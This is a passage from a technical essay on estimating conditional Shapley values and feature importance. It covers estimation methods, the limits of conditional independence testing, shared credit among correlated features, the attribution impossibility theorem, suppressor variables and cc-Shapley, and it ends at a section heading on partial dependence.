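No method can reach zero error, because the known features don't fully determine the model's output. For drug use, exact matching puts the lowest possible error at about 0.0436. The surrogate's error is 0.0005 above this minimum, the generative model's 0.0100 and the marginal method's 0.0198. So the generative model removed only about half of the marginal method's avoidable error. It removed no larger a share on the census data, since the surrogate achieved an error of 0.0250 there. Yet Frye and colleagues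 used the generative model for their census experiment on hidden dependence on sex.

For most real data the lowest possible error is unknown, so this measure can rank methods but can't show how close any of them is to the truth. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, point this out and add that errors for different coalitions may cancel in the Shapley formula. In their simulations, however, the methods ranked similarly whether judged by the errors for coalitions or by the errors in the Shapley values.

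Their comparison is less favourable to the surrogate. Its error was higher than that of the marginal method, which ignores dependence, on both red wine data (0.170 against 0.145) and census data (0.085 against 0.041). The two teams' census results are not directly comparable because the teams explained different predictors and weighted the coalitions differently. Olsen and colleagues' own version of the surrogate, whose input indicates which features are masked, did better than the original on every real dataset they tried, though on the census data it still did slightly worse than the marginal method.

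No method was the most accurate in every case. Methods that assumed the right distribution were usually the most accurate in simulations, but few analysts know the right distribution for real data. Regressions of the same type as the predictor also did well. On the wine data, for instance, random forests gave the best estimates of a random forest's conditional values.

### Adversarial random forests

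Neural networks take a lot of tuning, and many tables mix numbers with categories. Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, use a tree-based generative model instead. It works as follows:

1. Shuffle every column separately to make fake records with no links among the features.
2. Train a random forest to tell real records from fake ones. To succeed, its trees must split the data along the links that shuffling destroyed.
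3. Make new fakes by drawing each feature separately within a leaf, the group of records at the end of a tree's branch, and train a new forest on them.
4. Repeat until the forest does no better than guessing.
5. To fill in a feature, give more weight to leaves that fit the known values, pick a leaf at random by weight, and draw the feature from that leaf's distribution.

The method assumes that features are independent within each leaf. Suppose a leaf holds drivers aged 20 to 30 with 2 to 12 years of experience. The method could then produce a 20-year-old with 12 years of experience, who would have started driving at 8. Smaller leaves prevent this, but if they are too small, the new values barely differ from the old ones and important features look unimportant.

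Blesch and colleagues used this method to measure conditional importance in simulated datasets of 1,000 records with ten correlated normal features. With at least 20 records per leaf, a test at the 5% level flagged irrelevant features about 5% of the time. It detected the strongest effects every time, except when the predictor was linear and the true relationship was not. Larger leaves produced slightly too many false positives and smaller ones slightly too few. The same fitted forest can condition on any set of features.

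### When the second model is wrong

Each of these explanations depends on two fitted models, the predictor and the estimate of the conditional distribution. Hooker and colleagues argued that a sound importance measure needs the extra model, but errors in that model can be mistaken for facts about the world.

Suppose that $X_1$ has a standard normal distribution, $X_2 = X_1^2$, and $Y = X_2$. The predictor $f(x) = x_2$ is perfect. The conditional importance of $X_2$ should be 0, because $X_1$ determines it. But the covariance of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is $\mathbb{E}[X_1^3] = 0$, so an analyst who assumes joint normality will treat them as independent. The analyst then draws a replacement $\tilde X_2$ from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 2, whatever the value of $X_1$. The predictor's squared error rises from 0 to

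$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X_2 - \tilde X_2)^2\bigr] = 2 + 2 = 4.$$

The analyst would wrongly conclude that $X_2$ carries information about $Y$ that $X_1$ lacks. More records would not help, and neither would the Gaussian copula, because the correlation is still zero after rescaling. Near neighbours or a forest could find the link with enough data.

Ewald and colleagues show that, for any predictor, a non-zero conditional importance implies an association, but only if the conditional distribution is correct. The first premise can also fail. About 24% of the replacement values for the squared feature are negative, which is impossible for a square, so two predictors that agree on all real data could get different scores.

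The surrogate avoids this second problem. It uses the predictor's outputs only on complete, real records, so its training data is identical for any two predictors that agree on those records. A poor surrogate can still produce wrong scores, but they will be the same for both predictors.

### The limits of testing conditional independence

A significance test cannot protect against such mistakes without further assumptions. Blesch and colleagues warn that their test ignores errors in both fitted models, and Shah and Peters (2018) prove a more general limit in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. They consider tests of whether a feature $X$ is independent of $Y$ given other features $Z$. A test is valid at the 5% level if, for every distribution in which $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$, it raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time.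 They prove that for continuous data, any such test also detects a real association at most 5% of the time, whatever the association and however large the sample, so it does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random 5% of the time.

The proof works by hiding $X$ in the digits of $Z$. Suppose $Z$ is a patient's weight, 71.3 kilograms, and $X$ is their blood pressure, 128. Changing the weight to 71.3000128 barely alters the data, but the blood pressure can now be read from the weight, so it adds no information about $Y$ once the weight is known. A valid test must rarely reject conditional independence for the altered data, so it must also rarely reject it for the nearly identical original data. A test could look for hidden digits, but there are many ways to hide them, and Shah and Peters show that any test will miss at least one.

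The theorem also applies to the test based on adversarial random forests. With 1,000 records, the test detected strong effects every time, so it must give a false positive almost every time for some conditionally independent distributions. Those distributions may be as contrived as the example of the patient's weight. If so, the 5% false positive rate in the simulations is still useful evidence about data that resemble the simulated data, but an analyst has to use knowledge of the subject to judge whether their data do.

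Testing is easier when $Z$ has only two values, because the analyst can test for independence within each group. Valid and useful tests also exist when the distribution of $X$ given $Z$ is known, for example because an experimenter assigned $X$ at random.

For other cases, Shah and Peters propose predicting $X$ from $Z$ and $Y$ from $Z$, multiplying the two prediction errors for each record, and testing whether the average product is zero. This works in large samples if both regressions are accurate enough, and judging the accuracy of a regression is more familiar than judging an estimate of the whole joint distribution. But the test detects an association only if the errors are correlated on average, so it would miss the one in Ewald and colleagues' example, where $X_1$ affects the spread of $Y$ but not its mean.

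A small p-value for conditional importance can therefore reflect either a real association or a poor estimate of the conditional distribution.

### Attributions from unaltered records

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, propose not filling in features at all. Their definition of feature attribution requires an explanation to come from the unaltered dataset, because altered records no longer follow the distribution the classifier learned from. Retraining a model on every subset of features meets this requirement, but the usual version of SHAP does not.

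Their method, DFAX, sorts the records by the class that the classifier predicts. For each feature $s$, it compares how common the value $x_s$ is in the predicted class $y$ with how common it is in the other classes:

$$I(x, s) = p(x_s \mid \text{class } y) - p(x_s \mid \text{other classes}).$$

If a classifier labels a 20-year-old driver as high-risk, age gets a high score when ages near 20 are much more common among high-risk drivers than among the rest. The method still has to estimate densities, but estimating them one feature at a time is far easier than estimating a joint distribution.

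Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets by replacing features with random values, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracking the predicted probability of the original class, which should fall quickly if the ranking is good. Over the course of the replacements, the probability averaged 0.32 for DFAX, 0.46 for the best competitor, 0.52 for SHAP and 0.57 for a random ranking. In a breast cancer dataset with 314 genes, they kept the 157 highest-scoring genes for each cell and randomised the others. The classifier's prediction stayed the same for 96% of cells, compared with 80% using the best competitor's ranking.

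These tests evaluate the classifier on the kind of unrealistic input that the definition rules out. Li and Ting reply that they altered records only to evaluate the explanations, not to build them. But they also used these tests to choose how much to smooth the densities, so the altered records influenced the scores. They did not compare DFAX with any estimator of conditional Shapley values.

The method is useful to readers interested in the data because replacing the predictions with the true labels removes the classifier, and any errors it makes, from the explanation. However, the method doesn't account for how features work together. A feature can score highly even if it adds nothing to the others, and the scores don't add up to the prediction. Under the XOR rule, both coins score 0 because each lands heads half the time whether or not the two match, even though together they determine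 the outcome. Their conditional Shapley values were ¼ each.

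## Correlated features and shared credit

Conditional Shapley values divide credit among correlated features, so a feature with no effect on the target can receive some credit even when the conditional distribution is estimated perfectly. Chen and colleagues consider this an advantage for a biologist, who wants scores that are "true to the data", and a disadvantage for a loan applicant, who wants scores that are "true to the model". But shared credit can hide which of several correlated genes matters, which a biologist also wants to know.

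### A linear model with two correlated features

Chen and colleagues study the effect of correlation using the model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ and the record $(1, 1, 1)$. The features are standard normal, $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $r$, and $x_1$ is independent of both. The average prediction is 0 and the prediction for this record is 6. The marginal Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3 for any $r$.

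The conditional value of $x_1$ is also 1, because $x_1$ carries no information about the other features. If we know only that $x_2 = 1$, the expected value of $x_3$ is $r$, so the pair's part of the prediction is $2 + 3r$. If we know only $x_3$, it is $3 + 2r$, and if we know both, it is 5. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(2 + 3r) + \tfrac12\bigl[5 - (3 + 2r)\bigr] = 2 + \tfrac{r}{2}, \qquad \phi_3 = \tfrac12(3 + 2r) + \tfrac12\bigl[5 - (2 + 3r)\bigr] = 3 - \tfrac{r}{2}.$$

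At $r = 0.8$ the three scores are 1, 2.4 and 2.6. At $r = 1$ the correlated features get 2.5 each.

Now suppose that the coefficients are real effects, so that the model is a perfect copy of the process, and let the effects of $x_2$ and $x_3$ be $b_2$ and $b_3$. For the same record, the same steps give

$$\phi_3 - \phi_2 = (1 - r)(b_3 - b_2).$$

Correlation multiplies the gap between the scores by $1 - r$. The table shows four processes whose two effects add up to 5.

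| Effects of $x_2$ and $x_3$ (also the marginal values) | Conditional values at $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.4 and 2.6 |
| 0 and 5 | 2.0 and 3.0 |
| −1 and 6 | 1.8 and 3.2 |

In the third process, $x_2$ has no effect but gets 40% of the pair's credit. In the last one, raising $x_2$ lowers the outcome, yet $x_2$ has a positive score. Someone who knows $r$ can recover the effects by dividing the gap between the scores by $1 - r$, but this also magnifies any error. At $r = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in that gap becomes an error of 1 in the gap between the effects.

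Sharing credit can also move scores further apart. For a record with $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = -1$, an unusual combination at this correlation, the marginal values under the original model are 2 and −3. The conditional values are 4 and −5, because each feature on its own predicts that the other has the same sign.

### Where the blurring comes from

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call this problem "correlation distortion" and dispute claims that Shapley values solve it. They consider global scores, which divide up the variance of $Y$ that the features explain. Suppose that ten features are exact copies of one another and only the first affects $Y$. Each gets a tenth of the credit, so the real cause looks unimportant. Now suppose that the other nine each have an effect of $\gamma$ and the first has none. The features explain a variance of $81\gamma^2$, and the inert feature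 again gets a tenth of it, $8.1\gamma^2$. An independent feature with an effect of $\gamma$ would get only $\gamma^2$. (The paper gives the inert feature $\gamma^2d^2$, or $100\gamma^2$ here, which is more than the total.)

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) reports that engineers who study how uncertain inputs affect their simulations call this behaviour "Shapley's joke". The paper proposes another way of dividing the variance, which gives zero to an input that the simulation does not use, even if that input is correlated with ones it does use. This suits an engineer who wants to know which inputs to hold fixed, but it would not suit a doctor asking about the drug dose in the earlier example, which affected the response although the model ignored it.

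A measure can stay on the manifold and still separate correlated features. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend taking the accuracy lost by leaving a feature out and retraining, then dividing it by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. With effects of 2 and 3 and a correlation of 0.8, leaving out $x_2$ raises the lowest achievable squared error by $4(1 - r^2) = 1.44$, and leaving out $x_3$ raises it by 3.24. Dividing both by $1 - r^2 = 0.36$ gives 4 and 9, the squares of the two effects, using only the data distribution. Shapley values blur the features because they average over coalitions in which one feature acts as a proxy for the other.

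The division fails at $r = 1$, where both numbers are zero, and it removes the distortion completely only for linear relationships. Verdinelli and Wasserman call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain". For nonlinear relationships, they also consider what the loss of accuracy would be if the feature were independent of the rest. Computing that requires the regression function at combinations of feature values that may be rare or absent in the data, so it again requires extrapolation.

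### Forty genes among a thousand

Chen and colleagues tested whether shared credit helps to find causes. They took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding some noise. The data therefore kept the correlations found in tumours, and the researchers knew which genes determined the response.

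They then trained a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They computed marginal and conditional Shapley values for many samples, ranked the genes by the average magnitude of each type of value, and counted how many of the 40 causal genes appeared at or above each position in the two rankings. A random ranking would find about four causal genes in every hundred positions. Both rankings did better, and the conditional ranking recovered more causal genes than the marginal one.

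The lasso explains much of the difference. It tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the others, so it may drop a cause and keep a gene correlated with it. A dropped gene has a marginal score of zero, the same as hundreds of unrelated genes, but the conditional score ranks it above them. With a correlation of 0.8 and coefficients of 5 and 0, the dropped gene has a marginal score of 0 and a conditional score of 2, as in the table.

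An inert gene with the same correlation would also rise to 2. Since Chen and colleagues chose the causes at random, a neighbour of a causal gene had only about a 4% chance of being another cause, so much of the shared credit must have gone to inert genes. The ranking could still improve because the marginal scores did not rank the genes that the lasso had dropped. The result is good evidence that conditional values produce a better shortlist from a lasso, but not that a high score identifies a cause.

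The simulation also favoured any method that detects associations. All 40 causes were among the measured genes, and the response could not affect gene activity. Under those conditions, a gene that is associated with the response given all the other genes must be a cause. In a real tumour, an unmeasured process could drive both a gene and the response, but the simulation included no such process.

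Chen and colleagues' second result further weakens the case for on-manifold explanations. They replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients. Suppose that two features are identical and their coefficients must add up to 5. The lasso penalty is 5 for any split between non-negative coefficients. The sum of squares is 25 if the coefficients are 5 and 0 but 12.5 if both are 2.5, so an elastic net favors the even split. Marginal Shapley values of the elastic net recovered more causal genes than those of the lasso, and did about as well as the lasso's conditional values.

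The improvement therefore came from spreading credit, which a change to the model can achieve without an on-manifold explanation. Tuning and fitting the elastic net also took only seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a 2018 laptop.

A later study from the same laboratory was less encouraging. In *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response*, Janizek, Dincer and colleagues (2021) built 240 datasets from three kinds of features and four rules for the outcome, ranging from a simple sum to rules with interactions. They compared three linear methods with Shapley values for boosted trees and neural networks. All five methods found the true features when the features were independent and the rule was linear. With real leukaemia measurements as features, all five tended to do poorly, and their results varied a lot between datasets.

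Choosing the most accurate model did not reliably improve recovery of the true features. Janizek and colleagues trained twenty models of each of three types on resampled versions of the same data. Across all the models, those with lower test error tended to recover the true features better, with correlations of −0.77 and −0.82 on two datasets. Within a single type, the correlations lay between −0.22 and 0.19, and none was statistically significant. Twenty models are too few to detect a weak relationship, but the more accurate of two similar models may not have the better explanation.

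### Many accurate models for one dataset

Correlation makes this possible because it allows models with different coefficients to predict almost equally well. Suppose that $x_2$ and $x_3$ each have an effect of 2.5 and a correlation of 0.8. A model with coefficients of 2 and 3 has an expected squared error only

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(0.5x_3 - 0.5x_2)^2\bigr] = 0.5(1 - r) = 0.1$$

above the minimum. The part of the target that depends on these features has a variance of 22.5, so the loss is less than half a percent. A model with coefficients of 3 and 2 is exactly as good but ranks the features in the opposite order. Researchers call the set of models with near-optimal performance the Rashomon set, and *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a feature's importance can vary widely across it.

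Gradient boosting can produce such differences from random choices during training. It builds trees one after another, each fitted to the error left by the earlier ones. If the first tree uses $x_2$, it removes much of the signal that $x_2$ and $x_3$ share, which leaves less for $x_3$ to explain. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, derive that the feature used first should appear in $1/(1 - r^2)$ times as many splits as the other, or about 5.3 times as many when the correlation $r$ is 0.9. In their simulations the ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth three, so the effect exists but is much smaller than the formula predicts.

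The order of two features can thus depend on the random seed. In a breast cancer dataset, Caraker and colleagues found that the SHAP ranking of two tumour measurements, the largest perimeter and the largest area, reversed in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. They also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, and in 68% of the datasets they found a pair of features whose order reversed more than 10% of the time.

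### The attribution impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues prove that no choice of ranking method can avoid this problem. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the global importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. They define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to $f$ if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

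The theorem assumes that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, some model $f$ gives $j the higher score and another model $f'$ gives $k$ the higher score. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it places one of the two features higher, say $j$. Because it is stable, it also places $j$ higher for $f'$. But $\varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$, so a ranking faithful to $f'$ must place $k$ higher, which is a contradiction. The Lean proof assistant has checked the proof.

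The argument depends mainly on this assumption, which Caraker and colleagues justify by symmetry. If swapping $j$ and $k$ leaves the joint distribution of the features and target unchanged, then swapping the two inputs of any model that scores them unequally gives a model with the same expected error and the two scores exchanged. The models with coefficients of 2 and 3 and of 3 and 2 are an example.

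The same argument applies to conditional attributions. Caraker and colleagues prove that the impossibility extends to them when two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. In the linear example, conditional values bring the disagreement between the two models down from 2 against 3 to 2.4 against 2.6, but the order still reverses. This holds for global rankings too. For two correlated normal features in a linear model, the variances of their conditional scores across records satisfy

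$$\text{Var}(\phi_2) - \text{Var}(\phi_3) = (1 - r^2)(b_2^2 - b_3^2),$$

so for any correlation short of 1, the feature with the larger coefficient also has the larger average score. Conditional and marginal values order such a pair in the same way, and retraining reverses both orders together.

Caraker and colleagues' experiments cannot confirm this, because they used the "interventional" mode of the SHAP software, which, as they acknowledge, does not compute true conditional values. Their estimates of how different two effects must be for a stable ranking are also uncertain. At a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, the ranking reverses in 48% of comparisons in one of their tables and in none in another.

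### How far the theorem reaches

When the effects differ, whether both orders occur depends on how much extra error one allows. In the linear example, a model that scores the two features equally must have an expected squared error at least

$$\frac{(1 - r)(b_3 - b_2)^2}{2}$$

above the minimum. At a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.1 for effects of 2 and 3, but 0.9 for effects of 1 and 4. An analyst who accepts only models within 0.5 of the minimum will find that all of them rank the second pair correctly, and the theorem does not apply.

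The theorem also does not show that the data distribution is ambiguous. In the linear example, if both effects are 2.5 and the correlation is below 1, ordinary regression coefficients approach 2.5 each as the data grow, and the scores approach a tie, which correctly describes the distribution. Caraker and colleagues' statement that the ranking of symmetric features is a coin flip "even with infinite data and perfect estimates" is therefore not true of this example. Which feature scores slightly higher varies between finite samples, so the theorem rules out reading a strict order into a tie. It does not refute the argument that conditional values of an optimal predictor describe the distribution.

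Features with unequal causal effects can still receive equal importance, because different causal structures can produce the same distribution, as with the drug dose and the test strip. Suppose $x_3$ is a symptom of both $x_2$ and $Y$. With suitable coefficients, the joint distribution is the same as if $x_2$ and $x_3$ each had an effect of 2.5 on $Y$. The two features then have equal importance in an optimal predictor, under both marginal and conditional values, although changing $x_3$ would not affect $Y$.

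### Ties, averages and groups

The theorem supports reporting ties. Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models with different random seeds, averaging each feature's importance, and declaring a tie when the difference between two averages is small compared with its variation across models. In simulations with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of reversals among correlated features from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. To keep reversals below 5%, the number of models must be at least

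$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference between the two scores and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation across models. For the two tumour measurements, $\Delta/\sigma$ was about 0.15, which gives about 120 models.

Janizek and colleagues provide separate evidence for averaging explanations across models. On the leukaemia measurements with non-linear rules, averaged explanations recovered more true features than explanations of single models did, and the results varied less. Averaging can remove chance effects of training, but it cannot remove the credit given to an inert feature that is correlated with a cause in every sample.

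Scoring correlated features as a group avoids dividing credit among them. In the linear example, $x_2$ and $x_3$ together get 5 for the record $(1, 1, 1)$. This total is the same for marginal and conditional values, at any correlation, and for models with coefficients of 2 and 3, 3 and 2, or 2.5 each. Janizek and colleagues took a similar step when they applied their method to real drug responses from 285 leukaemia patients. They listed single genes, but also tested which biological pathways were over-represented among the top-ranked genes, and found that these included genes controlling how blood cells mature. A laboratory can use such a group score to choose a pathway to study, but not a particular gene within it.

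## From association to cause

The fourth premise holds in the weak sense that a property of the distribution rules out some processes. A laboratory that ranks genes usually wants to know more than that: which genes would change a disease if somebody switched them off. No explanation based only on a model and its data can establish this, as the drug dose and test strip examples suggested and two pairs of equations are enough to prove.

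### One distribution, two causal directions

In the first process, $X$ causes $Y$:

$$X = \epsilon_1, \qquad Y = 0.6X + 0.8\,\epsilon_2.$$

In the second, $Y$ causes $X$:

$$Y = \epsilon_1, \qquad X = 0.6Y + 0.8\,\epsilon_2.$$

In both processes, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. $X$ and $Y$ then each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. These numbers determine a joint normal distribution, so both processes produce the same distribution.

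An explanation depends only on the predictor and the data distribution, which are the same for both processes. The optimal predictor under squared error is $0.6x$ in each process, and at $x = 2$ every version of the Shapley value gives $X$ a score of 1.2. But setting $X$ to 2 changes the mean of $Y$ to 1.2 in the first process and leaves it at 0 in the second, where the intervention replaces the equation for $X$ without affecting $Y$. Any rule that infers the effect of $X$ from the explanation must give the same answer for both processes, so it is wrong for at least one. More records or a better explanation method, on or off the manifold, would not help.

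The example supports Freiesleben and colleagues' reply to Watson that conditional measures alone show only associations. Partial dependence plots, discussed below, are a counterexample to Watson's claim that such measures are necessary for finding causes.

Assumptions can distinguish the two processes, which match only because the noise is normal. Suppose instead that $X$ and $U$ are each 1 or −1, decided by independent coin tosses, and that $Y = X + U$. The part of $Y$ that $X$ leaves unexplained is $U$, which has the same distribution whatever $X$ is. In the other direction, the best linear prediction of $X$ from $Y$ is $Y/2$, and its error is 0 when $Y$ is 2 or −2 but 1 or −1 when $Y$ is 0. Because this error depends on $Y$, no linear process with independent noise in which $Y$ causes $X$ could have produced the data. The DirectLiNGAM algorithm uses the same asymmetry to find the causal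 graph of many variables, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.

Comparing several associations can also show the direction of causation. Suppose that $X_2$ is independent of $Y$ but becomes associated with it once $X_1$ is known. If the variables have no unmeasured common causes and no effects cancel out, the only possible graph is $X_2 \to X_1 \leftarrow Y$. Conditional tests can therefore help find causes, which may be what Watson had in mind. But this conclusion requires the two test results separately, and a Shapley value adds such results into one number.

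Freiesleben and colleagues list three situations in which a predictor can help with causal questions, and in each the analyst has more than the predictor and its records. The features may all cause the target and have no causal connection to one another, so changing an input changes the prediction in the same way that changing the feature would change the target. The analyst may know enough of the causal graph to adjust for the right features. Or the training data may include interventions as well as observations, so the algorithm can search for a predictor that stays accurate under both.

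### Suppressor variables

A feature can score highly on the manifold even if it neither affects the target nor is associated with it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a model can detect the disease better if it subtracts the blood pressure that is normal for the patient's age. Age is a suppressor variable here, a feature that improves prediction only by removing noise from another feature.

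In numbers, let $z$ and $d$ be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and let

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad y = z.$$

Here $x_1$ is the blood pressure reading, $x_2$ the part due to age and $y$ the severity of the disease. The predictor $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ is perfect. Consider a patient with $x = (0, -1)$, whose severity is 1. The average severity is 0. Knowing only that $x_1 = 0$ leaves the expected severity at 0, because a disease that raises the reading and an age that lowers it are as likely as the reverse. Knowing only that $x_2 = -1$ also leaves it at 0, because age is unrelated to the disease. Knowing both raises it to 1. The conditional Shapley values are therefore

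$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 0.5.$$

The model is optimal, the conditional distribution is exact and every input is realistic. The score of $x_2$ correctly reflects that age helps to predict the disease once the blood pressure is known. But a doctor who concluded from it that the disease is more common at some ages would be mistaken. The score of $x_1$ is not a causal effect either, because the disease raises the blood pressure and not the other way round. For this patient, the marginal Shapley values are even more misleading, at 0 for blood pressure and 1 for age.

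Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum standard, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives non-zero scores only to features that, taken by themselves, are associated with the target. They consider it necessary for most intended uses, including scientific discovery and the choice of interventions. It also matters to auditors, because a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex may be exploiting information in that attribute or subtracting the attribute's influence from another feature. In the example above, the model uses $x_2$, but its output is independent of $x_2$.

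In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how common methods behave in a similar problem with two classes. Permutation importance, partial dependence plots, LIME, Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. Conditional Shapley values also gave it a non-zero score, which depended on the values of both features.

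Two other on-manifold methods passed. One was the conditional partial dependence plot, the curve that Laura drew for Portuguese grades. It is flat for the suppressor because knowing the suppressor alone does not change the expected output. The other, FIRM, measures how much that curve varies. So an on-manifold method may or may not assign importance to suppressors. Conditional Shapley values do because they also include what a feature adds when others are already known.

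### How general the Shapley result is

Wilming and colleagues did find one kind of Shapley value that assigned nothing to the suppressor. It divides up $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a model explains. In the blood pressure example, $x_1$ alone explains half of the variance, $x_2$ alone explains none, and together they explain all of it. Fitting a new model to each set of features and applying the Shapley formula gives $x_1$ three quarters of the variance and $x_2$ one quarter. A method that takes less computation keeps the full model's weights and, for the features in each set, adds up each weight times that feature's correlation with the target. The suppressor's correlation is zero, so this method assigns all of the variance to $x_1$.

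The zero comes from this shortcut, which treats $x_1$ alone as explaining all of the variance when it explains half. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) therefore states that the result holds only for that example and that approximation. Haufe and colleagues say more cautiously that the behaviour of Shapley values may depend on the value function. Haufe co-wrote all three papers, so one research group is narrowing its own claim. The group's papers agree that suppressors receive credit under conditional Shapley values, which this debate is mostly about.

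The statistical association property is meant to protect discovery, but read literally, it can rule out a correct report of two causes. Under the XOR rule for two coins, neither coin is associated with $Y$ by itself, so a method with the property must give both coins zero, although turning over either coin changes $Y$. Martin and Haufe avoid this by stating the property in terms of the causal graph, in which each coin has an arrow to $Y$. They also argue that looking at features one at a time is not enough. XOR shows this, but their own example, in which $Y$ is the product of two coins worth 0 or 1, does not. Each coin in that example is informative alone, because learning that it is 0 lowers the expected product from ¼ to 0.

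### Finding the signal in small images

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark to test how often this matters in practice. The benchmark has 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels in two classes. The class changed the brightness of two patches on the left of the image. A distractor, unrelated to the class, affected the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right corner therefore carried no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to remove the distractor from the upper left.

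The researchers trained linear classifiers and scored each explanation method by how well it separated pixels associated with the class from the others. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even when the classifiers were almost always right, LIME and permutation importance stayed near 0.6. SHAP did moderately well but still highlighted the upper right corner, even with a setting that accounts for correlations among features. FIRM came close to 1, as did a method called Pattern, which measures how each pixel varies with the classifier's output.

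The benchmark counts a highlighted pixel as an error if it has no association with the class, even when the classifier relies on it. This test suits someone who wants to learn about the images, but not someone who wants to know what the classifier computes. All the relationships were also linear, and every informative pixel was informative by itself, so methods that evaluate pixels one at a time were at no disadvantage.

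### Collider bias and cc-Shapley

The blood pressure reading in the example is a collider, which is a variable with two causes. Its causes here are age and the disease. Two independent causes become associated among cases with the same value of their effect. Martin and Haufe argue that this collider bias can make the usual Shapley values misleading, and that removing it requires causal knowledge.

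In their main example, a patient ignores the doctor's instructions and eats breakfast before a glucose test. The measured glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest. Breakfast has no bearing on who has diabetes. But take a patient with a glucose reading of 125. If the breakfast contained 30 units of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is about 81%. If it contained 60, the breakfast explains much of the reading and the probability falls to about 3%. Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader could take it for protection.

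Their remedy, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, changes how the known features enter the calculation. When feature $j$ joins a coalition $S$, it contributes

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)].$$

The calculation uses the observed value of the feature under study but sets the others by intervention. Setting the glucose level cuts its links to both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast carries no information about diabetes and scores zero. Glucose keeps a positive score. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature always scores zero if the causal graph implies that it is independent of the target.

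In a second invented example, ordinary Shapley values give a real risk factor the wrong sign. The features are body mass index, blood glucose and average blood sugar. A high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes by construction, and it also predicts diabetes by itself. But two thirds of the weight in its Shapley value goes to coalitions that already contain one or both sugar measurements, and among patients with the same sugar levels, a higher body mass index can be associated with a lower risk of diabetes. The resulting Shapley value was negative, while the cc-Shapley value was positive.

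Martin and Haufe then generated 3,000 random linear processes with eight features each, and measured how one feature's regression coefficient changed when a second feature entered the calculation. Where the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it moved the coefficient far from its original value, but setting it by intervention did not. They used DirectLiNGAM to estimate the causal graphs from the data rather than supplying them. These were best-case conditions for learning causes without prior knowledge, because the simulated data had the linear effects and non-normal noise that the algorithm requires.

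They also predicted the level of one protein in cells from the levels of seven others, using a published causal graph. The protein PKC had a slight positive association with the target. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values were slightly positive. Nobody knows the correct scores for these data, so the match between the cc-Shapley values and the simple association shows that the method works as intended, but not that its scores are correct for the cells.

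The scores depend heavily on the graph. For the patient with $x = (0, -1)$, if the age component acts directly on blood pressure, so that $x_1 = z + x_2$, the cc-Shapley values are 0.5 for blood pressure and 0 for age. If a hidden $d$ drives both features instead, setting $x_2$ gives no information about $d$, and both scores are 0. The method assumes there are no such hidden causes, but the records are the same in both cases. The scores don't add up to the prediction of 1 in either case, because Martin and Haufe deliberately give up the requirement that they do.

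Even with the right graph, a high cc-Shapley value does not show that a feature is a cause. In the breakfast example, glucose scores highly because diabetes raises it, but a drug that lowered glucose would not cure the diabetes. The method removes the credit that a feature gets only because other features are known.

### Partial dependence as a causal effect

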